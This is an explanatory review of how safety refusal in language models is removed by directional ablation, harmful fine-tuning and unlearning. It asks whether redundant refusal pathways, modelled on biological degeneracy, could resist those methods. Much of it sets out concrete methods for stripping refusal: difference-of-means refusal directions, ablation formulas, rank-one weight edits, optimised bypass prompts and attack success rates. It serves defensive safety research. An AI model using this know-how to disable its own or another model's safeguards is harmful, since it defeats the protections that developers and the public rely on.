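# Redundant refusal pathways in language models and their resistance to fine-tuning, ablation and unlearning

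## Refusal in language models and three ways it is lost

In language models, refusal means declining a harmful request, such as one for help building a weapon. Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to write, and the knowledge needed to answer the request usually stays in the model. Since 2023, researchers have found that a small edit to a model's internals, or a little further training, can remove refusal while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact.

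Many biological functions survive damage because different parts can do the same job. Some researchers now try to build refusal in language models the same way, with more than one pathway. A pathway is a set of internal parts that can carry the signal from a harmful request to a refusal. Whether such refusal lasts longer depends partly on the method used to remove it, and the methods differ a good deal in what they change.

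### The parts of a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The small open model OLMo 2 1B has 16 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. The residual stream is the vector for one token as it passes through the layers.

Each layer holds two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that the vector at the end of a request can come to reflect a word near its beginning. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector out into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. One entry in that longer list is an MLP neuron, which is how *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the word. Both sorts of component read from the residual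 stream and add their output to it, an arrangement that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as a sum:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes for a particular prompt.

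Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what a component writes there persists unless a later component deletes it. Because the stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, components can also write in separate directions without interfering with each other. Twenty attention heads that all write "harmful" along the same direction may look like twenty backups, but erasing that direction removes the signal from all of them.

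### How developers train refusal

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it harmful prompts paired with refusals and adjust the weights to make each token of the refusal more probable. This training reduces the loss, which is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens of the desired answer. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes safety training in many languages, 91,642 such pairs made up only 4.2 per cent of the training signal. Another 25,103 examples were short harmless requests that the model should answer.

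Preference training comes after that, or replaces it. The model sees two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and training widens the gap in probability between them. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) credits this contrast with teaching its model which categories of request to refuse. It also reports that refusals written by people worked badly as the chosen answers. The model initially gave such text a low probability, and training to raise that probability made the model refuse too often and forget other things. Refusals that the model had generated itself had neither effect. Pairs can also be hard to obtain. *How I Aligned Your Model* got only 1,758 from harmful prompts, because the fine-tuned model never complied with most of them and so supplied no bad answer to reject.

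Safety training no longer aims only at outright refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training for GPT-5 that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards helpful answers that stay within safety limits, so the model may answer part of a borderline request or redirect the user. Most experiments on removing refusal concern the older behaviour of refusing outright, in open models whose internals anyone can inspect.

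### Measures of safety and ability

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. A second model usually judges the answers. A simpler method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if none appear. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used phrase matching to detect refusal and a separate judge to detect harm, because a phrase search cannot distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish.

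Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers usually measure it with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) instead reports the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so higher is better. Researchers measure general ability with standard tests, most commonly MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects. Coalson and Hong average six other tests and also report a score from 0 to 10 for conversation.

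These numbers mean little on their own. A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, has an attack success rate of zero, and an attack that stops a model from refusing may also damage it so badly that its answers are useless to the attacker. Results also depend on the test conditions. Arditi and colleagues' attack on Llama-2 7B succeeded on 22.6 per cent of requests with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) and on 79.9 per cent without it.

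Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, show how widely the measures can diverge. They trained three open models to refuse by supervised fine-tuning, by supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each decision, and by ORPO, a form of preference training. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests disguised in several ways, followed by over-refusal on XSTest, both in per cent.

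| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| Preference (ORPO) | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Plain supervised training gave the worst trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones in all three models. After it, Llama still answered a third of the disguised harmful requests and refused more than half of the harmless ones. The comparison with ORPO is slightly inexact because ORPO needs paired answers and so used a different set of prompts. Still, two models with nearly the same attack success rate can differ greatly in how often they refuse harmless requests, so a claim that a new kind of refusal is more robust needs to include both rates.

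### The refusal direction and its ablation

Much of the work on where refusal sits in a model starts from one subtraction. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and take the difference of the two averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A direction r is a refusal direction if removing it from the activations suppresses refusal and adding it to the activations of harmless prompts causes refusal. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate direction for every layer at each of several token positions after the request. They kept the candidate that best suppressed and caused refusal with the least effect on other behavior. They found such a direction in all 13 of the open chat models they tested.

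Ablation means switching off a chosen part or direction and observing what changes. For a direction, it subtracts from each activation h whatever part of h lies along r:

h′ = h − (h·r / |r|²) r

Suppose a model's residual stream has two dimensions, and at some layer harmful prompts average (4, 5) and harmless prompts average (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4) and |r|² = 9 + 16 = 25. If a new harmful prompt has h = (5, 5), its dot product with r is 15 + 20 = 35. Ablation therefore subtracts 35/25 = 1.4 times r, which is (4.2, 5.6), and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with r is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so h′ has no component along r.

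Applying the same formula to the two averages gives (0.16, −0.12) for both. The average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt are now the same point at this layer, so a later component that told them apart along r can no longer do so. Individual prompts still differ along the perpendicular direction, (4, −3), and a real model has thousands of perpendicular directions. It also has many layers, and the difference of averages at another layer may point in a different direction, while the ablation removes the same r at every layer. A second pathway that survives the loss of r has to use the directions that remain, or some computation that no single direction captures.

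The example also shows a flaw in the formula. The harmless average is 1.4 units from zero along r, and ablation moves everything to zero, where ordinary harmless prompts do not lie. This usually does little damage, but *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the result is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation. A drop in refusal after ablation is therefore only interesting if the model can still do other things.

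Even if ablating r removes refusal, r may be only one of several internal representations of it, with the others still unidentified. Barez and colleagues make this point about directions that steer behaviour, using refusal as their example.

### Ablation, fine-tuning and unlearning

The three threats differ in what determines which parts of the model change. In ablation, a person chooses a direction, attention head or neuron beforehand, and everything else stays fixed, with no training afterwards. Any part the experimenter did not choose still works, which makes ablation the cleanest test of whether a spare pathway exists. Ablation requires access to the model's internals. Anyone has this access to an open model, but for a closed one it is limited to the developer's staff or someone who steals the weights. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, considers both realistic.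 Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of ablation for a model with 70 billion parameters at under five dollars.

Fine-tuning can remove refusal even if nobody knows which parts of the model produce it. Someone supplies prompts and target answers, and training adjusts each trainable weight in the direction that lowers the loss on those answers. If the target answers are harmful, a pathway that still produces refusals keeps the loss high, so later updates change that pathway. Several groups showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmful answers undoes safety training. Here, "harmful fine-tuning" means any further training that weakens or removes refusal, intentionally or not.

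It comes in two sizes. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on:

W′ = W + (α/q) B A

The rank q is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets how strongly the update is applied. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with q = 16 adjusts 131,072, under 1 per cent as many. LoRA changes the matrix in only a few directions, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses this to add refusal without disturbing a model's reasoning. Ordinary LoRA training for another task can still accidentally weaken a model's existing refusal, according to *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025).

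There is a mathematical reason to expect little protection from a small q. Arditi and colleagues showed that a rank-one change to each affected matrix can write directional ablation permanently into the weights, with exactly the same effect. Fine-tuning that covers the same matrices can therefore make any change that directional ablation makes, and many others. Training may not find such a change, but withstanding ablation is still a narrower test than withstanding fine-tuning.

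Fine-tuning is also open to more people. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Llama 4 among the models that customers can tune, some in full and some only with LoRA. Customers can also tune Gemini, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains. Gemini is closed, so customers supply examples but never handle the weights, which means they can fine-tune the model but cannot ablate it. OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

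Developers can also weaken refusal by accident. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes preference training of models that already refused, using ordinary chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two answers. Refusal of harmful requests fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points in one version of the model and 6.8 points in a version prepared with safety data at an earlier stage. In the first version, refusal fell by 1.6 points on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, but by 15.5 points on the unsafe half of XSTest.

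Unlearning also trains the model and changes many of its weights, but its loss directly targets the behaviour or knowledge to be removed. A common form raises the model's loss on examples of that behaviour or knowledge and keeps it low on everything else. Developers mainly use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge, so that a model can reveal less if its refusal fails. Someone with the weights could use it to remove refusal instead. Harmful fine-tuning teaches the model what to output in place of a refusal, whereas unlearning may only train it not to refuse, so the output may be incoherent. Customers of a tuning service that accepts only prompts and wanted answers cannot set such a loss, so unlearning is available only to developers and people who hold the weights.

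Having several refusal pathways instead of one should help most against ablation, because the attacker has to find them all and cannot tell from the model which ones are still missing. Fine-tuning and unlearning look harder to withstand, since their losses keep acting on any pathway that still produces refusals. But the number of pathways may be the wrong measure of resistance. Earlier studies had found several refusal-related features in ordinary models, yet when Coalson and Hong removed a single direction from each of four models, attack success rose sharply in all of them, so any other refusal features in those models did not make up for the loss.

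## Deciding what counts as a second pathway: redundancy, degeneracy and compensation in biology

A model with several refusal-related features can still stop refusing when it loses one direction, so counting features is a poor way to count pathways. We need a rule for deciding when one part backs up another. Biologists faced the same problem with genes and neurons.

### Identical parts and different parts

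In the strict biological sense, redundancy means identical parts that do the same job. Degeneracy means structurally different parts that do the same job under some conditions and different jobs under others. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally set out this distinction in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), with examples from many levels of biology. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, illustrates it with boats. A boat with two engines is redundant, while one with sails and oars is degenerate. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, but the oars still work when there is no wind. In *Degeneracy* (2009), Whitacre and Bender mention a similar case in cells, where two chemical routes for breaking down glucose can substitute for each other if necessary.

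Redundancy and degeneracy look the same until the system is disturbed. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, discuss an experiment on the nerve cells that drive the gastric mill, the grinding teeth in a crab's stomach. Researchers can start the chewing rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide. The two rhythms are comparable, but different neurons and mechanisms produce them. A hormone made the rhythms diverge, even though it acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron in both cases. A signal from a sensory nerve affected both rhythms in much the same way. Paclet and Duprat conclude that the two circuits are degenerate with respect to the hormone and redundant with respect to the sensory signal.

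It makes little sense to ask whether a system has a backup without naming both the output and the disturbance. Félix and Wagner (2006), in *Robustness and evolution*, require the same of any claim that an organism is robust. For refusal, the output might be the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the disturbance might be ablation, fine-tuning or unlearning. Evidence about how refusal responds to one of these disturbances does not establish how it responds to the others.

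### Measuring overlap

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman gave the distinction a mathematical form in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). They started from mutual information, which is how much knowing the state of some elements S reduces uncertainty about an output O:

MI(S; O) = H(S) + H(O) − H(S, O)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Mutual information has no direction, so it can be high because the elements drive the output, because the output drives the elements, or because something else drives both. To isolate the first case, Tononi and colleagues injected random noise into the chosen elements only and measured the mutual information that resulted. For a system X with n elements, they defined redundancy R and degeneracy D as follows, with every MI measured under injected noise:

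R = [sum of MI(one element; O) over all elements] − MI(X; O)

D = sum over k = 1 to n of [average MI(k elements; O) − (k/n) MI(X; O)]

R is high when the amounts of information the elements carry individually add up to much more than the whole system carries, because the elements all carry the same information. D compares the information carried by groups of every size with a share proportional to their size. It is zero if half the elements always carry half the information, a third carry a third, and so on, and positive if groups typically carry more than that. *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) gives a version that splits the system in two in every possible way and adds up the information that both halves carry.

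A small example needs more than two elements, because D always equals R/2 when there are only two. Take four elements, each connected to three on–off outputs. A noisy element sends a random 0 or 1 down each of its connections, and an element without noise sends only 0s. An output turns on if it receives an odd number of 1s. Every output that a noisy element reaches is random and carries one bit of information about the noise, so the mutual information in bits is the number of different outputs that the noisy elements reach.

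| | Independent | Identical | Partly overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that any two elements share | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Outputs in the whole system | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Information from 1, 2, 3 and 4 elements | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 5, 6, 6 |
| R | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |

For the overlapping system, R = 4 × 3 − 6 = 6. Its straight-line values are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, so D = 1.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 = 5. This system can lose any one element and still reach all six outputs, while the identical system has only three outputs but can still reach them after losing any three elements.

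Paclet and Duprat describe a fully redundant system as not degenerate, but this formula still gives the identical elements a score of 4.5, not far below that of the overlapping ones. The measure separates the two designs better in larger systems. With ten elements that each reach three outputs, identical elements score 13.5, while elements that share each output with exactly one other element score 27.5.

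The calculation quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. Albert and colleagues point out that a network of 100 elements has more than 10³⁰ possible splits, and a language model has far more than 100 attention heads and neurons. They also note that R is a single number and does not identify which elements are redundant. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, worked with simulated networks of ten genes. When they tried 100 genes, their entropy estimates reached an upper limit once they disturbed more than about 20 at a time. The formulas define overlap precisely, but researchers who want to find backups in a real model have to remove parts and see what happens.

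Removal experiments can also mislead. As Kocaoglu and Alexander cut connections in their first set of networks, measured degeneracy rose. They suspected that the measure was counting isolated genes, which never changed state, as genes with excellent backup. After they made every gene flip at random now and then, degeneracy fell with cutting, as expected. Similarly, if ablating an attention head leaves refusal unchanged, another part may have taken over, or the head may have had nothing to do with refusal. The test may also be too coarse to detect a change. Paclet and Duprat recall that surgeons long thought they could cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, without affecting behaviour. Deficits appeared once researchers tested the two sides separately.

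### Duplicate genes and distributed robustness

Geneticists have run the removal test on almost every gene in yeast. Giaever, Chu and colleagues made thousands of strains that each lacked one gene (*Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, 2002). Only about 19 per cent of the genes were essential for growth in a rich medium.

When a gene is lost, a duplicate can sometimes take over its function. The biologist Andreas Wagner contrasted this with distributed robustness, in which many different parts contribute to a function and the system as a whole makes up for the loss of one. Félix and Wagner give the example of a long chain of chemical reactions whose end product slows the first enzyme. This feedback keeps the output steady, even though no enzyme in the chain can replace another.

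Wagner argued that distributed robustness matters at least as much as duplicate genes, partly because duplicates tend to diverge in function. Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003), in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the yeast gene deletions that have no visible effect. The true share may be higher, and some of the other deleted genes may be unnecessary under laboratory conditions, so we cannot attribute all the remaining cases to distributed robustness. Still, duplicates clearly leave many of these deletions unexplained.

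Distributed robustness can easily be mistaken for a pair of backups. Félix and Wagner describe two genes in the worm *C. elegans*, gap-1 and sli-1, which both restrain the signal that induces cells to form the vulva. Worms that lack only one of the genes develop the normal pattern of cells, but worms that lack both form too much vulval tissue. The genes restrain the signal in different ways, and neither is a copy of the other. Félix and Wagner explain that the same three cells form the vulva over a range of signal strengths. Losing one gene strengthens the signal but keeps it within this range, while losing both pushes it above the range. Two attention heads could behave in the same way if a single refusal pathway produces a stronger signal than refusal requires. The model would then still refuse after losing either head, but not after losing both, even though it only ever had one refusal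 pathway.

Whitacre and Bender compared redundant and degenerate designs in a simulation with 16 proteins and eight traits. Each protein could contribute to two traits, and each trait had four proteins that could contribute to it. In the redundant version, proteins came in groups whose members could contribute to the same two traits, while in the degenerate version the proteins' traits overlapped only partly. Whitacre and Bender deleted genes and let the remaining proteins shift their contributions between their two traits to restore the original trait levels. They counted a system as intact if its fitness stayed within 5 per cent of its starting value.

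After 300,000 search steps, Whitacre and Bender had found about 660 combinations of deletions that left the degenerate system intact, against 280 for the redundant one. At the start, the degenerate system survived 38 per cent of single deletions and the redundant one 30 per cent, although both had the same number of proteins per trait. This gap narrowed during the search.

The extra robustness comes from chains of substitution. If trait A loses a protein, a protein that serves both A and B can shift to A, and one that serves B and C can then fill in at B. A group of identical proteins has no such links to the rest of the system, so it has to absorb the loss alone. *Networked buffering* compares partial overlap to an organisation whose members have overlapping job descriptions.

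Two features of the simulation matter for anyone who wants to copy this design into a language model. Its proteins follow a rule that always redistributes their effort towards the original traits, but a model's weights do not readjust in this way when someone ablates a direction. The degenerate system could also fail in many more ways. Among the deletions that caused damage, Whitacre and Bender counted about 1,900 distinct outcomes, compared with 90 in the redundant system. They welcomed this variety because evolution can select from it, but it does not help a developer who wants a model to keep refusing.

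### Substitution at once and adaptation over time

When an organism loses a gene or another part, other parts can compensate by taking over its function, either at once or after adaptation. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace the first report of compensation after a gene deletion to work on yeast in 1969. More recent experiments in zebrafish are the most informative because researchers can disable a zebrafish gene in two ways. They can mutate it permanently or inject a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that temporarily stops the cell from using the gene's messenger RNA to make protein.

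The two methods often disagree. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) studied *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel growth. Temporarily suppressing the gene caused severe vessel defects, but most fish with a permanent mutation looked normal. Rossi and colleagues set out to test the suspicion, explained in *Genotype to Phenotype*, that the morpholinos used for suppression are toxic and cause the defects themselves. Toxicity should harm mutants and normal fish equally, but the mutants were less sensitive to the same morpholino and had raised the activity of related genes. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports the same pattern for a different gene.

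In *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure*, researchers identified a substitute gene by suppressing it. Zebrafish embryos with a mutated *bag3* gene developed normally, and so did embryos without the mutation when the researchers suppressed the related gene *bag2*. But when they suppressed *bag2* in the *bag3* mutants, the embryos developed severe heart and muscle defects, much like those that follow temporary suppression of *bag3*. The mutants had also strongly increased their production of Bag2. This response to the loss of *bag3* makes the experiment better evidence of a backup than the worm experiment.

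*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) then identified a trigger. A mutated gene often produces faulty messenger RNA, which the cell destroys, and this destruction switches on related genes. Mutants that made no messenger RNA from the damaged gene did not compensate and had worse defects. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* likewise found that compensation for the gene *appb* required the faulty RNA to decay and did not depend on how much of the protein remained. Temporarily suppressing a gene in fish also removes the protein, but does not produce the trigger. The cell responds to the faulty RNA without separately detecting whether the protein's function is being performed.

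Compensation can therefore fail even when a capable substitute exists. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes two muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Extra *smyd1a* can rescue fish that lack *smyd1b*, but losing *smyd1b* does not increase *smyd1a* activity, so the fish still become ill. Compensation can also depend on timing. The *appb* researchers saw it in human nerve cells only early in development, while *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* cites zebrafish work in which older mutants compensated and younger ones did not.

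When someone ablates part of a language model, only parts that already work can take over immediately, which researchers call self-repair. Slower adaptation needs further training. Adaptation in a zebrafish embryo tends to help the embryo, but whoever chooses a model's training data decides what the model adapts towards. A developer can disable one refusal pathway during safety training and keep training until the model refuses without it. Harmful fine-tuning also adapts the weights, but the attacker's examples reward compliance, so the training does not favour rebuilding any refusal behaviour the model has lost.

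### Backups that protect a tumour

Degeneracy preserves a function even when people want to stop it. Some lung cancers depend on EGFR, a cell-surface receptor that triggers growth, and the drugs gefitinib and erlotinib block it. The tumours shrink at first and later become resistant. Engelman, Zejnullahu and colleagues (2007), in *MET amplification leads to gefitinib resistance in lung cancer by activating ERBB3 signaling*, found extra copies of the gene for another receptor, MET, in 4 of 18 resistant tumour samples. MET reactivated the same growth signal by a different route. In a cell line that had become resistant this way, blocking MET made gefitinib effective again.

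A second pathway hinders someone trying to strip refusal from a model, much as MET hinders a doctor treating a tumour with gefitinib. Developers face the same problem when they try to unlearn hazardous knowledge. If a model stores a dangerous procedure in several overlapping forms, removing one may achieve little. Long follow-up is also necessary, since the cancer drugs worked at first and a short trial would have looked like a success.

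### Failures that several pathways share

Suppose an attack disables each of k pathways independently with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is p^k, which falls exponentially as pathways are added. With p = 0.5 and five pathways, it is about 0.03.

Independence is a strong assumption. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several pathways together, as bad fuel stops both engines. Let c be the probability of an event that disables all k pathways. With probability 1 − c it does not occur, and the pathways then fail independently as before. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

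P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) p^k

With c = 0.3, p = 0.5 and k = 5, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.031, or about 0.32. The shared weakness makes total failure about ten times as likely as the 0.031 expected without it. These values of c and p are only illustrations, but the way the result changes with k does not depend on them.

| Pathways (k) | No common cause (c = 0) | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
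| 2 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.30 |

The chance of total failure never falls below c, however many pathways there are. Going from five pathways to ten lowers it from 0.32 to 0.30, while keeping five and halving c lowers it to 0.18. A developer who already has a few pathways should therefore work next on making them fail for different reasons.

The comparison with biology is also weakest here. Most biological backups evolved against damage that struck more or less at random, such as mutation and injury, and Whitacre and Bender's simulation deleted genes without looking for those whose loss would do the most damage. Someone attacking a language model looks for the most damaging changes. Pathogens do something similar, but they cannot practise on an exact copy of their host, whereas anyone with an open model's weights can practise on an exact copy of the model.

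The attacker can also try again. If ten different attacks each have the 0.32 chance above and succeed or fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability 0.98. With c = 0, the figure is 0.27. Both figures understate the attacker's chances, since a real attacker learns from each failure, and one person who finds a common cause can publish it for everyone else. Against a determined attacker, c depends on whether a common cause exists and how hard it is to find, rather than on luck.

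### Three criteria for refusal

A set of parts should count as a second refusal pathway only if it differs in structure from the first, can produce refusal on its own, and does not fail from the same cause.

Whether two pathways differ structurally depends on the level at which one describes the model. Attention heads that share a refusal direction count as several structures at the level of heads but as one at the level of directions, so anyone claiming that two pathways differ structurally has to say whether they are comparing directions, heads or neurons. Paclet and Duprat face the same problem with nerve cells, where the same inputs can count as redundant or degenerate depending on whether the description includes the strength of their connections.

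To test whether a pathway suffices alone, an experimenter has to disable all the others and measure refusal again, along with over-refusal and general ability. Disabling one pathway at a time cannot distinguish a true backup from slack like that in the worm's signal. Paclet and Duprat take an example from a recent review, in which a neuron may have four strong inputs, each able to make it fire, or four weak ones that work only in certain combinations. Both arrangements can survive the loss of an input, but only the strong inputs suffice alone. Finding the concept of harm in two places inside a model does not establish that it has two refusal pathways either. *What Is Redundancy?* (Bohm, Adami and Hintze, 2026) separates overlap in what inputs contain from the way inputs relate to the output, and says that researchers routinely confuse the two. A direction may carry the information that a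 request is harmful without being able to make the model refuse, much as *smyd1a* can do the work of *smyd1b* but is not activated when the fish needs it.

The last criterion has to be defined for a specific attack. The crab's two circuits responded differently to a hormone but alike to input from a sensory nerve. Similarly, refusal may survive when either pathway's direction is ablated, yet both pathways may fail together under fine-tuning. The fine-tuning loss acts on both, so the training itself could be the common cause.

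## Locating the parts of a model that produce refusal

Researchers have to find the parts of a language model that produce refusal before they can apply these three criteria to it. Early work identified the refusal direction. Later studies found many directions and thousands of neurons involved in refusal, and one found that changing a single neuron can stop a model from refusing. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things.

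### One direction in 13 models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Developers had trained some by fine-tuning and others by preference training, so the result did not depend on one kind of safety training. The researchers read the activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers that follow a user's request, where a model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer.

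They tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and adding it at a single layer on 100 harmless instructions. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. A further test, on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench set, supports the claim that it is necessary more strongly for some models than for others. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

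| Model | No attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With its default system prompt, Llama-2 70B almost never gave a harmful answer, even with the refusal direction removed. The prompt contains explicit safety instructions, which may trigger refusal through a pathway that does not use the direction. However, Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's content did not fully explain the difference between the two model families, so this result is only weak evidence of a second pathway.

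Ablating a direction at every layer also does not show which layers matter. A 2026 replication on Llama 3.1 8B compared three versions of the attack on 100 harmful requests. Removing layer 12's direction from all 32 layers succeeded on 97 per cent of requests, as did removing each layer's own direction. Doing the latter at every layer except 12 succeeded on 98 per cent. These results show redundancy in the attack's edits rather than in the model's refusal mechanism. If layer 12 could sustain refusal by itself, leaving it alone should have preserved some refusals. It probably could not do so, because each layer works on what earlier layers have written, and the attack had already removed the signal from those layers.

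### Searching for more directions

The difference between two averages yields one direction for each layer and token position. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead. They froze the model's weights, started from a random vector r and repeatedly adjusted r to lower a loss with three parts:

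L = λ₁ L(ablation) + λ₂ L(addition) + λ₃ L(retention)

The ablation part is low if the model answers harmful requests after r is removed. The addition part is low if adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests. The retention part is low if removing r leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged. The λs set how much each part counts. The resulting directions removed refusal about as well as the difference of averages and did less damage. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 before ablation, 52.8 with the difference of averages removed and 56.7 with the trained direction removed.

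Wollschläger and colleagues then trained several perpendicular vectors together, b₁ to b_N, so that every mixture of them with non-negative weights would also work as a refusal direction. These mixtures form a cone, which for two vectors is the wedge between two arrows at right angles. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would reduce refusal. At each training step, the researchers tested random directions from inside the cone as well as the vectors at its edges.

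"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. With more dimensions, the least effective directions in each cone removed refusal less reliably, and this happened sooner in smaller Qwen models. Larger models may have more room for such directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

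A cone contains infinitely many refusal directions, but they are not all separate pathways. Even the directions along its perpendicular edges may belong to a single mechanism. Ablating one of them leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but the next layer computes its output from the ablated activations and can change that component.

Suppose the stream has three dimensions, the first along r, the second along v and the third for everything else. A harmful prompt gives (2, 1, 6). The next layer reads the amount along r and adds the same amount along v, which gives (2, 3, 6). Cosine similarity measures how strongly v is present, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vector (2, 3, 6) has length 7, so its cosine similarity with v is 3/7, or 0.43.

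Ablating r before that layer changes the stream to (0, 1, 6), which still has a component of 1 along v. But the next layer now has nothing along r to copy, so the stream stays at (0, 1, 6) and its cosine similarity with v is 1/√37, or 0.16. Removing r has cut the similarity with v by more than half, even though the two directions are perpendicular. In this example the influence runs only from r to v, but when Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of averages, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

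They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer in question,

cos(x, a) = cos(x after ablating b, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(x after ablating a, b)

where x is the activation. They added a fourth part to the loss, which penalises any change in these similarities, and searched again. They found a refusal direction independent of the difference of averages, then another independent of both, and so on. Later directions generally removed refusal less well, though all did much better than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together raised the attack success rate each time, and four or more beat the difference of averages. Ablating several differences of averages from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

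A gradient search can also find directions that no real prompt would activate. To check for this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised prompt text to suppress the first independent direction. They succeeded, and the resulting prompts got past refusal 36 per cent of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. They acknowledge a weakness in their method, which is that every search used the same target answers. They had generated these answers by ablating or adding the difference of averages, which may have steered the searches towards mechanisms that resemble it.

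### Recognising harm and refusing

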